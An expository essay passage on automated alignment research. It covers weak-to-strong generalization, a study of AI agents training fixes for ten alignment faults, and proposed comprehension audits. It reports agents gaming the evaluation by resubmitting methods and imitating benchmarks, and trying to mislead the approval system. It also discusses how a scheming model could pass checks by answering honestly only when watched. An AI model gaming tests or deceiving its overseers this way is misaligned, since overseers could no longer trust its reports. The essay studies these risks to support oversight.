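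The argument shows how a confident and mistaken assessment could arise, but not how likely one is. Its claim that AI research will be worse than human research in this respect rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and on failures of current models that people caught. Carlsmith's plan to begin with experimental research, which people have a good record of evaluating, is only a partial answer. Agents may run the experiments well, but somebody still has to decide what the results imply for the next agent, and that may remain a conceptual question however many experiments the agents run.

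### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization is an experimental approach to part of this problem. In 2023, Collin Burns, who had earlier developed contrast-consistent search, and others at OpenAI used a weak model to stand in for people supervising a more capable AI. Researchers train the weak model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a stronger model on those labels. They then compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels:

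Performance gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between *W* and *C*, or 75% of the gap. A strong model that only copied the weak one would recover none of it. Strong models can do more than copy. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, for example, they outperformed the weak models that taught them.

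Carlsmith describes how developers might use this idea when people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. The developers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. A scheming model could defeat this test by answering honestly wherever it expected people to check. Even without scheming, a language model trained on human writing may imitate people's mistakes more easily than those of a small model, so good results with a weak AI supervisor might overstate how well the model would do with a human one.

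The performance gap is a single number that a program can compute, so it is a convenient target for automated research. In 2026, Wen and others had AI agents search for methods that increased it. But computing it requires correct labels, so the agents could work only on problems whose answers people already knew.

### Automated researchers and measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten common faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

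Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. The score for a benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

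The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their highest-scoring methods also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and a selected method for each fault still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They submitted one version of each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would score well by luck.

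Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But all the agents had read human research, and 98% of their methods for flattery built on the same published approach. So the experiment suggests that the agents could choose a direction without an expert's help, but it provides little evidence about how they would do without earlier human work.

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a single step of the induction. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model.

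This is an impressive result for such a small amount of data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also used Petri's scores to guide its search, so some of the improvement may be specific to Petri. In this experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one's measured behaviour. The induction also requires establishing that the stronger model isn't scheming, which is harder.

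The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 trajectories (records of their work) for cheating, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the system that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. None of these methods became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating it failed to recognise in its own work. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

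Their results partly answer Bowkis and colleagues by showing that AI agents can already do useful alignment research when people have a good way to measure success. The results don't settle the dispute about fuzzy tasks, because for each of the ten faults, people had decided in advance what to measure and had a second benchmark that could reveal whether an improvement was real. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the harder work they left out. If the vault's owner asked the same agents to build a truthful reporter, the only benchmarks would be cases people had labelled, and a human simulator would do perfectly on those.

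### Keeping people's understanding in step

People can also lose track of the research because there is too much of it. Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour tasks a day while a person still presses the button to approve them. He thinks developers would by then have handed over the work in practice, whatever their official procedure was.

Bodkin and colleagues report signs of a move in this direction. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

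They also studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but longer code or fewer obvious faults could also explain the drop. Leading companies' private projects may not follow the same pattern.

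In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work. An independent auditor selects an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training. At short notice, the people responsible attend a meeting like a thesis defence and explain what they did, why, and what they found. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person has to show adequate understanding.

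If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. The aim is to detect a general loss of understanding without auditing everything. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if *f* is 25% and 90 if *f* is 5%. This assumes that projects fail independently and that auditors recognise a failure when they see one.

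No company has tried these audits, so nobody knows how well auditors can tell understanding from a rehearsed explanation. Auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, and competition would give companies a reason to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues recommend independent oversight of the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement that applies to every leading developer.

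Even a well-run audit would not require people to explain the deeper causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody can yet do that reliably. A team could therefore pass while knowing nothing about what its model represents internally but does not output. The audits would be more useful against the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because people who understood ten safety studies would be more likely to notice that all ten shared an assumption. If an agent's method or experimental design depended on an argument that nobody on the team could follow, the team should fail the audit, and the company would have to stop and deal with the problem before the next handover.
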